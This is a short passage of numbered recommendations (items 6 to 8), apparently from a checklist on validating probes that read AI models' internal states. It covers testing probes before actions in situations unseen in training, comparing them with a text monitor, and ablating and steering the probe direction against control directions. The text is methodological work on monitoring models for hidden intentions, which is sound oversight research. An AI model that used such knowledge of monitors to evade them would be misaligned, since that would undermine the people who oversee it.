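6. Run the probe before the action, in kinds of situation that were absent from training. Only then can a developer claim that it predicts behaviour.
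7. Give a good text monitor the same information at the same moment. If the probe does better, it adds practical value over that monitor, though this is no evidence of access to hidden intentions.
8. Ablate the probe direction and steer along it, with random and unrelated learned directions as controls. If only the probe direction changes the behaviour in the expected way, the developer can say that the model uses it.
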